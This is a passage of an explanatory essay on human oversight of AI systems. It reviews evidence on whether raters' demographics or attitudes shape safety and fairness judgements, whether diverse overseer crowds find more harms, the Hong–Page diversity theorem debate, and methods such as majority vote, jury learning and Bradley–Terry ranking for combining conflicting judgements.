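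Every rater judged every conversation, so differences between raters cannot come from which conversations they received. Researchers could therefore use the data to divide the variance in judgements among conversations, individuals and groups, but the paper does not report this. Instead, it compares agreement within each group. White raters agreed with one another more often than members of other groups did, and multiracial raters did so less often. This comparison does not show whether the groups reached different verdicts, since two groups can have the same level of internal agreement but give opposite answers.

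The 36,400 ratings in this part of the dataset come from only 104 people, including 23 Black raters and 13 multiracial ones. Researchers therefore have to compare any gap between groups with the variation within each group.

Cleaning the data can affect such comparisons too. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they had rushed or given every conversation the same label. Those removed included six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. The exclusions may all have been justified, but a rater who sincerely thinks every conversation is safe gives the same answers as one who labels them all safe without reading them.

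Trust and safety experts at the company disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe. The experts also define the guidelines for raters, so the disagreement may reflect the rules they apply as much as any greater ability to recognise harm.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether people judge attacks on their own group differently than outsiders do. Some participants tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race, gender or combination of the two. Other participants then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rules. Members of the targeted group found hate speech in 50% of the conversations they judged, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, which is not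 a significant difference.

Weidinger and colleagues also combine the two rules, but they give the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Neither figure is consistent with the 41% they report for each rule separately, so the separate figures are safer to use.

The nine-point gap for hate speech is about the size we would expect if group membership explained a little over 1% of the variance. It is weaker evidence than a gap of the same size in DICES would be, because only 17% of the conversations had both insider and outsider raters. The two groups rated different conversations in the rest, which could account for some of the gap.

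The raters' explanations suggest that insiders and outsiders paid attention to different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive message. This difference would matter even if both groups flagged conversations at the same overall rate, because they would be flagging different ones.

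Members of a group tended to judge hate speech about that group more harshly than outsiders did. However, they were not significantly more successful than outsiders at making the chatbot break the rules when their attacks concerned their own group.

### Where demographics explain little

The strongest evidence against a general demographic effect comes from research on which facts an algorithm may fairly use. Albach and Wright extended the bail questions to six kinds of decision, including loans, insurance and child protection. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that Albach and Wright tested 4,536 possible relationships with gender, race or education and found 21 that were significant. An ordinary 5% threshold would have produced about 227 by chance, so they must have applied a much stricter one. Their result rules out widespread large differences, but a threshold that strict would miss many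 small ones.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that Araujo and colleagues found no significant link between fairness judgements and age, gender or education, but that judgements did vary with participants' knowledge of the field, beliefs about equality and concern for privacy.

Studies of hateful language have had similar results. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Wojatzki and colleagues in which 40 men and 40 women judged 400 German statements about women. The men's and women's judgements were consistent with each other, particularly for extremely misogynistic statements. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite a study in which Salminen and colleagues had workers from 50 countries rate social media comments. Average ratings differed significantly between countries, but ratings varied more between individuals than between countries.

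Nationality can still matter despite that last finding. Groups can differ reliably even when individuals within each group differ far more, as in the example with four raters. But organisers who recruit one person from each of ten countries learn very little about national differences, because each country's result depends on the person they happened to recruit.

A study can also miss a difference because it has too few participants. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited enough people to detect medium-sized differences between men and others or between white and non-white participants. They recruited too few legal professionals to detect a medium-sized difference reliably, so their study cannot rule one out.

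### Attitudes and experience as predictors

Where researchers measured both demographics and attitudes, attitudes usually predicted judgements better.

| Study | People judging | Demographics | Attitudes or experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsley and colleagues | 2,179 | Odds ratios of 1.56–1.89 for gender and 1.25–1.84 for sexual orientation; no harsher ratings by race | Harsher ratings from people who met more discrimination |
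| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | 329 | No significant effect on average ratings | Almost 1 point out of 7 between political extremes; 0.7–0.8 points on juvenile records for bail hearings |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues | 109 | No significant difference between men and women in agreement with experts | 8–15 points more agreement from left-leaning workers than from right-leaning ones |

The comparison somewhat favours the questionnaire over demographics. A questionnaire about sexism and a task about sexist tweets measure almost the same thing, so the answers should be related. The workers in that study also judged the tweets before filling in the questionnaire, which may have affected their answers to it.

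Demographic groups can also judge differently because their attitudes differ. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that political identity in the US increasingly overlaps with race and religion, so researchers who include politics in an analysis may attribute to it some of the effect of race and religion. Kingsley and colleagues, by contrast, left political leaning out of their models. If the women in their sample were more left-leaning than the men, some of the apparent effect of gender may have been due to political leaning.

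The same attitude can also make people stricter about some language and more lenient about other language. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues, which found that annotators who were conservative or held more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic but more likely to call African American English toxic. An organiser who only counted the comments each person flagged could miss this difference.

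Direct experience seems to matter most when it is close to the decision. Attending a bail hearing was associated with different judgements about bail, but serving on a jury was not. This makes people with relevant experience harder to find. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had served on juries, been in prison or been victims of crime, but fewer than 15% of their sample had attended a bail hearing.

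Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied an algorithm that awarded a qualification to Mechanical Turk workers. People rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than the effect of telling them that it was very biased against particular groups. Gender, age and education had no significant overall effect on the ratings, but the algorithm's decision affected the ratings of women and less educated participants more strongly.

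Organisers who recruit people with direct experience of an algorithm should record what it decided about them. A panel made up only of rejected loan applicants may notice problems that successful applicants overlook, but its members may also judge the system more harshly because it turned them down.

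## Does a more diverse group of overseers do better?

Whether a more diverse group does better depends on its task. A group searching for harms benefits if its members notice different things, and a group making an estimate benefits if its members' errors cancel out. When a group judges fairness, there may be no right answer to measure its judgement against.

### Finding harms

Suppose overseers work separately and each has some chance p of noticing a particular harm. The group misses the harm only if every member does, so its chance of finding it is:

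1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

An invented version of the job-portrait tagger has two faults. It calls older applicants "frail" and labels headscarves "costume". An older overseer has a 0.30 chance of noticing the age fault and a 0.02 chance of noticing the headscarf fault. For an overseer who wears a headscarf, these chances are reversed.

| Crowd of ten | Finds the age fault | Finds the headscarf fault | Faults found on average |
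|---|---|---|---|
| 10 older overseers | 97% | 18% | 1.15 |
| 9 older, 1 headscarf wearer | 96% | 42% | 1.38 |
| 7 older, 3 headscarf wearers | 92% | 70% | 1.62 |
| 5 of each | 85% | 85% | 1.70 |

Ten older overseers are nearly certain to find the age fault, so replacing one of them with a headscarf wearer barely lowers the chance of finding it, and more than doubles the chance of finding the other fault. Organisers who recruited only older overseers would need 59 of them to match the evenly mixed group of ten.

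An even mix isn't always best. If the organisers considered the age fault ten times as serious, eight older overseers and two headscarf wearers would do best, and ten older overseers would do better than an even split.

Mixing the two kinds of overseer doesn't help if both have the same chance of noticing each fault, and it can do harm. If the newcomers had only a 0.10 chance of noticing the age fault and were no better than the others at noticing the headscarf fault, an even mix would lower the chance of finding the age fault from 97% to 90%.

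Organisers therefore need to know whether a particular background changes what people notice. It clearly did in the Google Translate case, where the relevant background was being able to read Persian. But in the study by Weidinger and colleagues, people attacking the chatbot had no significant advantage if they belonged to the targeted group.

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* reports interviews with twelve practitioners from nine technology companies, who said they brought in users partly to overcome their own teams' blind spots. They struggled to recruit people with the relevant identities and experience, and to guide them without passing on those blind spots. Passing them on undermines the formula, which assumes that one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely. If the organisers give ten varied people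 the same list of searches, all ten may miss the same fault.

The formula applies to false alarms too. If each overseer has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting some harmless behaviour, a crowd of ten has a 40% chance of making at least one such report. A group that reports more problems has not necessarily found more real ones, so someone has to verify the reports before comparing groups.

### Estimating a quantity

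Organisers may instead want a number that someone could later check, such as the percentage of portraits with a wrong tag. If they average everyone's estimates, the following identity always holds:

squared crowd error = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true figure is 10% and three overseers estimate 6%, 12% and 15%. Their average is 11%, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual errors are −4, 2 and 5, and their squares average 15. The estimates differ from their own average by −5, 1 and 4, and the squares of those differences average 14. The identity gives 1 = 15 − 14.

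It holds because each person's error is the crowd's error plus the difference between that person's answer and the crowd's average. When we square this sum and average over everyone, the cross-terms average to zero because the differences from an average add up to zero.

The political scientist Scott Page called this the "diversity prediction theorem". It guarantees that the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average member's. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that the two terms on the right both depend on the same estimates. Organisers therefore can't raise one and hold the other fixed, even though the theorem seems to put diversity on an equal footing with accuracy.

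If the third overseer had said 21% instead of 15%, for example, the variance would have risen from 14 to 38. The average squared individual error would also have risen, from 15 to 47, and the squared crowd error from 1 to 9. The overseer who said 12% would then have been closer to the truth than the crowd.

Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page attributed the "madness of crowds" to like-minded people who are all wrong, because a crowd can also be badly wrong while its members disagree wildly. Page made much the same point in a book, where he advised against choosing the most diverse group. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* likewise concludes that the identity cannot show by itself that diversity helps, because it holds whatever people estimate.

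### Errors that people share

Averaging works best when people's mistakes are independent. Overseers who have read the same instructions or seen the same misleading example tend to err in the same direction, and adding more of them does little to correct this.

Suppose errors average zero, everyone's errors have the same variance, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. A crowd of n people is then as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of 100 is as precise as about nine independent people (100 / 10.9).

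| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 people | Worth of 100 people | Worth of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A crowd of any size is worth at most 1/r independent people, which is ten when the correlation, r, is 0.1.

A mixed crowd could help by making people's errors less correlated. If the 100 people are split into two groups of 50, and errors correlate at 0.1 within each group but not at all between them, the crowd is equivalent to about 17 independent people. If the correlation between the groups is 0.05, it is equivalent to about 12, and if it is 0.1, mixing the groups has no benefit.

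*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which crowds that combined intuitive and analytical judgements did better than crowds that used only one kind. In the first two, the errors of an intuitive and an analytical judge were less correlated than those of two judges of the same kind. In the third, the mixed crowds beat purely analytical ones even though individual analytical judges were more accurate than intuitive ones. However, the researchers changed only how people thought about the question, not the kinds of people in the crowds.

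The results for demographic diversity are less encouraging. de Oliveira and Nisbett (2018) used simulations and surveys to compare socially mixed crowds with homogeneous ones, and found that the mixed crowds were typically not much wiser. Small mixed crowds did better only when social identity predicted people's estimates with at least a moderate effect size.

In the earlier example, group membership explained 2% of the variance, but knowing the size of that effect is not enough to tell whether mixing the groups will help. If the truth lies midway between the two groups' averages, the average estimate of ten people from one group has an expected squared error of 0.118, on a scale where the variance of individual estimates is 1. Drawing five people from each group reduces this to 0.098. If the truth instead equals one group's average, replacing five of ten people from that group with five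 from the other raises the error from 0.098 to 0.118. Organisers who don't know the truth can't tell which case applies.

Diversity may have another benefit when people interact. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues, who randomly assigned people in Southeast Asia and North America to ethnically mixed or homogeneous groups that traded in an artificial property market. Everyone had the information needed to work out what the properties were worth. In both places, the mixed groups priced them more accurately and were less prone to bubbles.

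The random assignment makes this better evidence that ethnic mix can affect accuracy than a comparison of existing teams would be. But the traders could learn from one another's prices, while crowdworkers who judge images alone can't learn from one another, so their organisers shouldn't expect the same benefit.

### The Hong–Page theorem

The most famous argument for diverse groups concerns problem-solving, in which people improve on one another's solutions. Hong and Page (2004) reported that a team picked at random from a diverse pool could beat a team of the best individual performers, a result they published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Others have since cited the result to argue for diversity in hiring and university admissions, and for democracy.

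Their theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, of which exactly one is best. A "problem solver" is a rule that takes any solution and returns one at least as good, and running the rule twice gives the same result as running it once. Hong and Page then make three assumptions:

- Every solver sometimes fails to reach the best solution.
- Whatever the current solution, unless it is already the best, at least one solver in the pool can change it.
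- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

From these it follows, with probability one, that there are numbers N and N₁, with N at least as large as N₁, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random will together beat the N₁ best individuals from a larger draw of N. (The theorem also needs every solution to have a different value, a condition that Hong and Page left out.)

Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver turns a into b and c into d, but gets stuck at b. Its average score over the four starting points is 0.75, the highest in the pool. A second solver turns b into c but gets stuck at a and c, and averages 0.69. Two copies of the best solver still score 0.75, because both get stuck at b. Together, the best solver and the second one always reach d and score 1.

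In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) objected that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool working together always succeeds and that the best solver working alone sometimes fails. A large enough random team wins because it contains a copy of every solver in the pool.

She illustrated this with a die whose faces stand for six different solvers, with solver 1 the best. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce every solver at least once. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty results will almost certainly give fifty copies of solver 1. The varied fifty beat the fifty copies, but employers don't hire fifty people from a pool of six, and real colleagues, unlike copies, don't get stuck in exactly the same places.

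Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which does not need clones. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated it with 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver has three numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with the numbers 12, 4 and 5 checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 5, and keeps going through the numbers until none of them leads to a higher value. The next member of the team then starts from that point.

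Across 1,000 runs, teams of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers tended to use the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

Thompson ran her own version and argued that the benefit came from randomness. Teams she chose to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random team. But she measured diversity as Hong and Page had, by counting the positions in which two solvers' lists differ. By this measure, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are maximally different, although they use the same three steps.

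Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended the original interpretation and concluded that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Grim and colleagues also note that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", but found value in her discussion of randomisation.

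The replies defend the simulation better than its use in arguments about experts. A real expert does well on new problems of the same kind, but being the best solver on a random landscape is mostly luck. Grim and colleagues found that the numbers 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best solvers on one landscape and in none of the best on the next two. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in value, so that skill could carry over from one landscape to another, teams of experts typically beat the more diverse teams.

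Romaniega proved a theorem in which a group chosen for ability outperforms a diverse group. He assumes that one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse, and that the group stops if two members keep reversing each other's changes. The theorem shows how much Hong and Page's result depends on the assumption that nobody ever makes a solution worse. It doesn't show that ability wins in general, because his assumptions are as carefully chosen as theirs.

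*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. The kind of task probably matters. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimates, but ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems.

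There is another gap in using Hong and Page's research to justify recruiting by age or ethnicity. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained when the research came out that "diversity" meant differences in how people represent and tackle a problem, which need not match differences in race, gender or age.

The model is still useful for thinking about some audits. When Twitter users tested the image-cropping algorithm, their different ideas about what to try next helped the group make progress. In most paid crowds, people never build on one another's work this way.

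### Judging fairness

People who judge fairness often disagree about which of two solutions is better, unlike the solvers in Hong and Page's model. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* modifies a model of scientific inquiry so that researchers hold different standards, and finds that under certain conditions they reach more satisfying results than researchers who share one standard. The scientists are simulated, but the model at least allows for the kind of disagreement that arises over fairness.

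Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues ran the closest experiment on people judging an algorithm, reported in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (2019). They recruited 90 American workers on Mechanical Turk, half of them women, to decide which facts about a defendant an algorithm should use to predict reoffending. The data came from the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and included COMPAS scores.

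The workers considered 11 predictors, such as age, race, sex and earlier charges. Two of these, height and dominant hand, were fakes that the researchers included to check that workers understood the task. A chatbot presented each predictor with a graph of how it related to reoffending. Workers then voted privately on whether to include it and gave their reasons.

Thirty people worked alone, and the other 60 worked in anonymous groups of three. In ten "structured" groups, a randomly chosen leader decided when to move on, while in ten "unstructured" groups everyone had to agree. If a group's first vote was not unanimous, its members voted again after discussion.

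The overall majority favoured every predictor except race, height and dominant hand. Workers who voted alone agreed with this majority 72.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% in unstructured groups and 86.4% in structured ones. Only the difference between structured groups and individuals was statistically significant.

Members of structured groups also changed their minds more often, in 30.2% of second votes against 15.1% in unstructured groups. Some switched for good reasons. In one group, a worker pointed out that drink-driving is a felony in some states and a misdemeanour in others, and persuaded the rest of the group to exclude the degree of the charge.

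In structured groups, women changed their vote in 39.6% of second votes and men in 18.6%. In unstructured groups, the rates did not differ significantly. The leader's sex had no significant effect on how often women changed their vote. Women may have found the arguments more persuasive or felt more pressure to agree, and the votes don't show which.

Van Berkel and colleagues scored each group's diversity by combining the differences in age, gender, race and family income between its members. They plotted this score against the group's agreement with the overall majority. More diverse groups tended to agree with the majority more, particularly after discussion.

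This is weak evidence even for that limited claim. It rests on 20 groups, and the researchers report no statistical test of the pattern. They did not deliberately vary the groups' diversity, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each group's own votes also helped determine the majority.

Agreement with a majority also doesn't measure accuracy. If 70% of a crowd wrongly approves a harmful tag, the group that agrees with the majority most often will make this mistake most often. A group that varies in the same ways as the whole sample might agree more with the sample's majority just because it resembles the sample.

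The votes on race show how much the scoring standard depends on whose votes set it. Majorities in both kinds of group excluded race, but most of the 30 people who worked alone did not. If the researchers had set the standard by the majority vote of those 30 alone, a group would have lost marks for excluding race.

Most workers rejected the two fake predictors, height and dominant hand, which van Berkel and colleagues take as a sign that the workers understood the task. But the graphs for both predictors showed a clear relationship with reoffending, so one could argue for including them. The paper does not report whether the more diverse groups rejected the fake predictors more often.

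Van Berkel and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not make an opinion "correct", but argue that it may make a decision more widely acceptable. That is a reasonable aim, but they conclude that the diverse groups showed "higher performance", which sounds as if those groups were more often correct, a result the study does not have. They also suggest that anonymity let groups benefit from different perspectives without the prejudice that can arise when people know who they are talking to. To test this, they would have needed groups whose members could see one another's identities.

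### An experiment on audit teams

None of these studies randomly assigned people to mixed or uniform audit teams and then counted the verified harms each team found. The National Science Foundation awarded Carnegie Mellon University $625,000 for a project, planned for 2021 to 2024, on using volunteers and crowdworkers to find bias. The project summary includes plans for new ways to recruit a diverse crowd and combine its findings, but no plan to compare that crowd with a uniform one.

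Records from software bug bounties could show how often different people find the same fault, and whether newcomers find faults that established testers have missed. The analogy is limited, because a tester can usually demonstrate a security hole by breaking in, while people may disagree about whether a caption is demeaning. Testers also choose which bounties to enter, so a programme that attracts a more varied group may also attract a larger or more skilled one.

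To test the effect of diversity directly, researchers could first plant some known faults in a system, so that they could tell what every team missed. They would recruit people of two backgrounds and measure each person's testing skill beforehand. They would randomly form teams of ten, some entirely from one background, some entirely from the other and some evenly mixed. All teams would get the same time, tools, pay and instructions.

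Reviewers who did not know which team had sent a report would decide whether it described a real harm. They should come from both backgrounds, because reviewers can share a team's blind spots. The researchers would count distinct verified harms, including any they hadn't planted, and record false reports separately.

If overseers work alone, researchers can record what each person finds, then calculate what thousands of different combinations of people would have found together. If overseers talk to one another, researchers have to form real teams. Comparing the results from both setups would show whether a diverse team gains from noticing more things or from discussing them.

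The number of teams needed depends on how large a gain researchers want to detect. In the tagger example, the mixed crowd found 0.54 more faults on average than ten older overseers. With about 12 teams of each kind, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance threshold. If mixing added only 0.1 faults, they would need about 340 teams of each kind, or 6,800 people for that comparison alone.

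The mixed teams would also have to beat the better of the two uniform teams, not just their average. Suppose teams from one background found ten harms, teams from the other found four, and mixed teams found eight. The mixed teams would beat the average of seven, but an organiser who wanted to find the most harms would recruit only from the first background.

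## How should conflicting judgements be combined?

Organisers who collect judgements from a hundred people usually have to combine them into one decision. The right method depends on why people disagree. If a message is about either cars or motorcycles, anyone who chooses the wrong topic has made a mistake, and the method should cancel mistakes out. When people judge whether a caption demeans someone, they may disagree because they hold different values. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore treats people who label data as voters who can legitimately disagree, and not only as unreliable sources of a correct answer.

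Experts also disagree with one another. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only about half of the web links they assessed.

### Majority vote

Majority vote is the standard method. It is easy to understand, and organisers need no information about the voters. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for combining labels from language models, cites studies in which majority vote did better than more complex statistical methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly accurate labellers.

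Majority voting works less well when the people who disagree with the majority have something in common. Suppose 100 overseers judge a case that portrays a particular group, and 12 of them belong to that group. Nine of the 12 flag the case, as do 18 of the other 88. Organisers who follow the majority will clear the system because only 27% of overseers flagged the case. That total doesn't show that 75% of the overseers from the group portrayed objected, compared with about 20% of the others.

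Small panels make this worse. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses a dataset of online comments, each rated by five people. If 12% of raters belong to a group and organisers assign comments at random, 53% of the comments about that group will go to panels with none of its members, and only about 1.4% will go to panels where its members are a majority.

Some organisers give more weight to overseers they consider reliable. If they measure reliability by how often someone agrees with everyone else, they may give less weight to people who noticed a problem others missed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, similarly objects that organisers can raise agreement scores by removing dissenters. Its claim that high agreement requires this is too strong, since clearer instructions can also raise agreement, but the score alone doesn't show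 whether organisers clarified the instructions or removed dissenters.

Majority labels can also make a system look better than its users would judge it to be. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.73 once researchers accounted for the labels of people outside the majority.

One remedy is to add judgements that the majority left out. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) derives rules that describe what different groups consider unsafe. For most demographic groups, it found rules that picked out items the group judged unsafe and the majority judged safe. It suggests adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. However, its rules can only make an item count as more unsafe, so they can't represent the complaint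 that the majority flags too much, which lay auditors made about Perspective API's treatment of reclaimed slurs.

### Weighting to a population

Organisers can weight judgements so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. This doesn't help a group that is small in the population as well as among the people judging. The table repeats the invented case with different weights for the group portrayed.

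| Weight of the group portrayed | Total flagging the case |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 12% | 27% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 60% | 53% |

The group would need more than 54% of the weight for its objections to produce a majority. If the group makes up 5% of the population, weighting lowers the total from 27% to 23%.

Organisers also have to decide which population to use. For the job-portrait tagger, they could choose the country's residents, the company's applicants or only the rejected applicants. Each choice is defensible and could give a different result.

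Averaging ratings instead of counting votes preserves some information about how strongly people object. But an average of 2.7 out of 10 could mean that everyone was slightly uneasy, or that 27 out of 100 people gave the maximum and the rest gave zero. The spread of the ratings distinguishes the two cases. Fleisig and colleagues built a model that predicts this spread as well as the average. They suggest sending comments with a large predicted spread to human moderators.

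### Separate reports by group

The most direct way to show the disagreement in the invented case is to report that 75% of the group portrayed flagged it, compared with 20% of everyone else. A developer who sees only that 27% of the crowd objected learns how many people disagree, but not who they are or why.

Because it comes from only 12 people, the 75% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%. The organisers can be confident that members of the group object more often than other people, but not that most members would object. Dividing the 12 further by age and sex would leave only a few people in each category. The figure also doesn't show why three members saw no problem.

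Reports by group depend on the categories that organisers choose. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead grouped labellers by how much they agreed with one another. Predictions based on these clusters were more accurate than those based on majority labels or on a separate model of each labeller. This fits evidence that attitudes often predict judgements better than demographics do. But a cluster defined by agreement has no obvious name, so organisers may not know whose view it represents.

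Michelle Lam told Stanford HAI that developers should learn about conflicting judgements and then decide explicitly where they want their system to align. This is better than settling the conflict by majority vote without noticing it, but it leaves the final choice to the company whose product is under scrutiny.

### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, an organiser must state in advance whose judgements will count. Gordon and colleagues first train a model to predict how each person in an existing dataset would rate a new comment. The organiser then allocates the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men, divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software draws 100 juries that fit this allocation, predicts each juror's rating and takes the median of the juries' average ratings.

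In a test of the method, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments, and 16 of the designs were analysed. The people who had labelled the training data were 74% White. On average, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the same share of non-White jurors as the labellers, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. These juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve more divisive comments, on which pairs of labellers disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

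The experiment shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better. No juror read the new comments. Instead, the model predicted the chosen jurors' ratings, with an average error of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This was much lower than the standard classifier's 1.05, but a rating of 1 already counted as toxic, so an error of 0.62 could easily change a juror's vote.

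The organiser's choice can also determine the outcome. In the invented case, suppose the organiser draws many 12-person juries and averages their votes. If six seats on each jury go to members of the group portrayed, an average of 48% of jurors will flag the case. With seven seats, the figure rises to 52%, a majority. Gordon and colleagues' software can find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. If this were published with the verdict, readers could see whether the outcome depended on a single seat.

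Gordon and colleagues recognise that an organiser could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors, deliberately or by accident. They also warn that a company might use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend that organisations disclose the make-up of their juries, and compare the resulting debate to how parties in American courts can object when jurors are removed on improper grounds.

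### Ranking from paired comparisons

Organisers with hundreds of possible problems need to know which to examine first. They can ask overseers to rate every case, but one person's 7 may be another's 4. Asking overseers which of two cases matters more avoids this difficulty.

The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains, it gives every item a hidden score and assumes that the relative scores alone determine the chance of one item winning against another. If the scores are sᵢ and sⱼ, then:

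P(people choose i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

When people judge cases in pairs, their choices can be combined by giving each case a score that reflects how often it would be chosen over another. Two cases with equal scores each win half the time, and a case with a score of 0.5 beats a case with a score of 0 in 62% of comparisons. Software finds the scores that best fit people's choices, and can rank all the cases even if nobody compared most of the pairs. The method suits many kinds of crowd task. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021), for example, used it to rank the statements in consumer contracts. The researchers collected six judgements of each pair and discarded the pairs that tied, although a tie is evidence that two statements are similarly important.

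*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a model with a single set of scores treats differences between people as noise around a shared ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people want different things, such a model ranks items by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an item to the alternatives.

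Averaging can give a case the same place in the ranking whether everyone chooses it slightly more than half the time or a small group thinks it should always come first. If everyone chooses the case in 56% of its comparisons, the average is 56%. The average is also 56% if 12% of people always choose it and everyone else chooses it half the time.

A Bradley–Terry ranking does not necessarily follow the majority. *Differential Voting* (2026) explains that the model follows the majority on any single pair but behaves like a Borda count across many pairs. Suppose 55 overseers want to review a hiring tool first, a lending tool second and a photo app third. The other 45 would put lending first, photos second and hiring third. A majority would review hiring before lending, but lending wins an average of 72.5% of its comparisons because everyone puts it above the photo app, while hiring wins only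 55%. The model therefore ranks lending first. This ranking may be a sensible compromise, but organisers would be wrong to call lending the majority's first choice.

Organisers could estimate a separate ranking for each person, but this takes many more comparisons, because one person's choices may reveal little about another's. A compromise is to fit a shared model with some parameters for each person, as *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) did with clinicians' judgements.

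### A crowd ranks 306 cases

In their preprint *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons to learn which disparities in AI agents' decisions people most wanted reviewed. The decisions were ordinary ones, such as whether to book a clinic through an app or by telephone. GPT-5.4, a language model, wrote scenarios with two reasonable options, based on activities in the American Time Use Survey. It then invented 20 characters for each demographic or political group being compared and made the decision as each character. The groups were six racial groups, three gender identities or five political positions.

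The researchers kept a scenario if the groups' choices differed significantly, and otherwise had the model write another, up to three times. Two researchers then screened the results for wording that gave away the characteristic under test, which left 506 cases. The researchers showed the crowd 306 of these, six for each combination of 17 areas of life and three characteristics.

Through Prolific, 500 US adults made 8,010 choices about which of two cases should have priority for an AI-bias review. Of the adults, 199 made ten choices each and explained them, and 301 made 20 each without explanations. The 306 cases form 46,665 possible pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model had to infer most of the comparisons.

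Participants agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance. The researchers repeatedly showed 30 of the pairs to different people, and two people who judged the same pair chose the same case 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is the level of agreement we would expect if, in each of these pairs, 62% of people preferred one case and 38% preferred the other. Such a weak preference is hard to detect from a few votes, but most cases appeared in at least 50 comparisons, which was enough for some to stand out.

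The model placed 36 cases reliably above average priority and 34 reliably below it. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, an average of 17 cases passed the same test. That number appears to include cases both above and below average, so the right comparison is with all 70. The crowd's preferences were therefore real, but about a quarter of the 70 may have stood out by chance. The other 236 cases were not reliably different from average, so their exact positions mean little.

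| Case | Largest difference between groups | Gap in points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a job interview | 65% of Pacific Islander characters joined the other applicants' conversation, but no White or Asian ones did | 65 | 1 |
| A stranger at the door | 80% of female characters set off a siren, compared with 15% of male ones | 65 | 29 |
| Name tags for a class | All non-binary characters made their own, compared with 50% of male ones | 50 | 276 |
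| Arriving at a fishing tournament | 85% of Native American characters went to the visitors' tent, compared with 20% of Hispanic or Latino ones | 65 | 278 |
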